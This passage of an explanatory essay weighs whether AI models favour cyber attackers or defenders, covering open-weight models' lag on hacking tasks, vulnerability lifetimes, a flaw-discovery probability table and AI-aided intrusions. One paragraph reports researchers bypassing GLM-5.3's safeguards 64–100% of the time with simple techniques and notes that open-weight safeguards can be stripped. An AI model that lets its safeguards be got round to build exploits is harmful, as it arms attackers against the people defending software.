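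Attackers without such access can turn to open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and its maker can't withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best ones in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treated that wider gap as weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. It also warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump made by Mythos Preview.

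Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gives a similar figure using a different measure and the newer GLM-5.3. Because the two estimates are so close and their methods differ, they don't show whether the gap is still shrinking.

Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits if customers think open-weight models are dangerous, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. GLM-5.3 did far worse than Sol in the Windows tests, so it does not match the strongest models at every task.

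The delay gives selected defenders about half a year with better tools than most attackers have, which is very little time at the speed of past searches. If people find and fix old flaws at the rate Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, with an average lifetime of 1,501 days, in four months they would remove about 8% of the flaws they would eventually find, and in seven months about 13%. To remove 95% in four to seven months, they would have to work 21 to 37 times faster. AI models may have made searching that much faster for some projects, and Mozilla's 271 fixes in one Firefox release are a good sign. But nothing suggests that developers, who have to review and release the fixes, have sped up nearly as much.

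According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expected that during 2027 open-weight models would match the Astra models' ability to break into a network like AISI's. That fits AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months, which falls between March and June when counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November.

Restricting access to strong models also leaves out many defenders. A volunteer who maintains a small library may have no better tools than a criminal, and could already face a government attacker that has its own strong model or has stolen one.

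### Does heavy investment favour the defence?

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws to argue that when both sides spend more, the attacker gains at low levels of spending and the defender gains once spending is high enough. For example, an army with few soldiers can't guard a whole border, so the first extra soldiers on both sides mostly help the invader find a gap. Once the defenders can cover the border, further increases help them more.

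The 50-flaw example behaves the same way. Suppose both sides make the same number of runs, each run has an independent 1% chance of finding each flaw, and the defenders fix everything they find before the attacker strikes. The table gives the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw that the defenders missed. In the last column, the defenders' model cannot find one of the 50 flaws, but the attacker's model still has a 1% chance of finding it on each run.

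| Runs on each side | Defenders can find every flaw | Defenders can't find one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 91% | Over 99% |
| 500 | 28% | Over 99% |
| 700 | 4% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | Over 99% |

The middle column rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument predicts. It also shows that defenders with weaker models can limit a stronger attacker. Past a certain point, a stronger model doesn't help the attacker, because he can use only the flaws the defenders have left. Even if his model found all 50 flaws, 700 runs by the defenders would hold his chance of success to about 4%.

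The last column shows how fragile this is, because one flaw that the defenders' model can never find keeps the attacker's chance near 100%, however much the defenders spend. Evidence is mixed on whether weaker models have such blind spots. On Conduit, the models other than the best one together found most of the known flaws. On Windows, models often read the faulty code and reported nothing. They may be unable to find those flaws, or they may have a very low chance of finding them, which more runs would overcome.

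The argument also assumes that the program is finished, but developers keep adding code. Alexopoulos and colleagues leaned towards the view that new flaws arrive at least as fast as old ones disappear. If so, defenders have to keep spending at the high level that favours them. Companies might do this for browsers and operating systems, but it is hard to imagine two volunteers doing it for a library they maintain.

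### Sparse or dense?

Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each fix noticeably reduces what an attacker can find if a program has few vulnerabilities, but makes almost no difference if it has very many. Suppose defenders fix 40 flaws, and each of the attacker's runs has a 1% chance of finding each flaw that remains. If the program began with 50 flaws, the fixes raise the number of runs the attacker needs for an even chance of finding one from two to seven. If it began with 5,000, the attacker's first run will still find about 50.

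Two searchers seldom find the same flaw, which suggests that flaws are dense, although differences in how hard flaws are to find could produce the same result. The number of old flaws in OpenBSD has fallen, which suggests that flaws can run out. Carlini and colleagues also lean toward the view that flaws can run out. Their conclusion begins with Raymond's slogan and argues that there are only so many kinds of vulnerability.

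The answer also depends on who is searching. In August, searches by Mythos and Codex Security suggested that curl was nearly free of flaws, until AISLE's system found six more. Flaws can be sparse for the models that have already searched the code and dense for the next one, so an empty result from a weak model should not reassure anyone who expects a stronger attacker. Schneier's question is still useful for choosing where to spend money. Intensive searching makes most sense for a small, stable program, where the flaws may run out. For a huge program that changes every week, layers of protection and quick patching may be the better investment.

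### Anthropic's forecast

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because defenders will be able to fix bugs before new code ships. They compare the models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mostly help attackers but which are now a standard defensive tool. They also expect a difficult transition, when attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release their models carelessly.

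The comparison with fuzzers is reasonable but optimistic. Fuzzers have removed thousands of bugs, yet Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no sign that this shortened the lifetimes of Linux's memory flaws. Fuzzers also don't write exploits, which is where the newest models have improved most. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its view that a careful release can protect defenders, because it sells restricted access to its models, though this doesn't make the view wrong. The company's forecast has no date, so only a very long period of successful attacks would count against it.

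AISI gives a more limited reason for hope. Mathur reports that, whatever a model can do in a test, an attacker still has to get into a network and avoid or outrun the people watching it. Haigh thought the newest models could probably break into some British organisations by themselves but that such attacks would be detectable, though detection only helps organisations that respond in time.

So far, attackers have had little need for undiscovered flaws. The NCSC has recorded several incidents since September in which attackers used AI tools to break into organisations, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The attackers used tools that anyone can download to scan for systems exposed to the internet and try lists of weak passwords. This let them find in minutes weaknesses that could have gone unnoticed for years. They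 did not use new vulnerabilities or known but unpatched ones, so searching source code for flaws, with a weak or a strong model, would not have stopped them.
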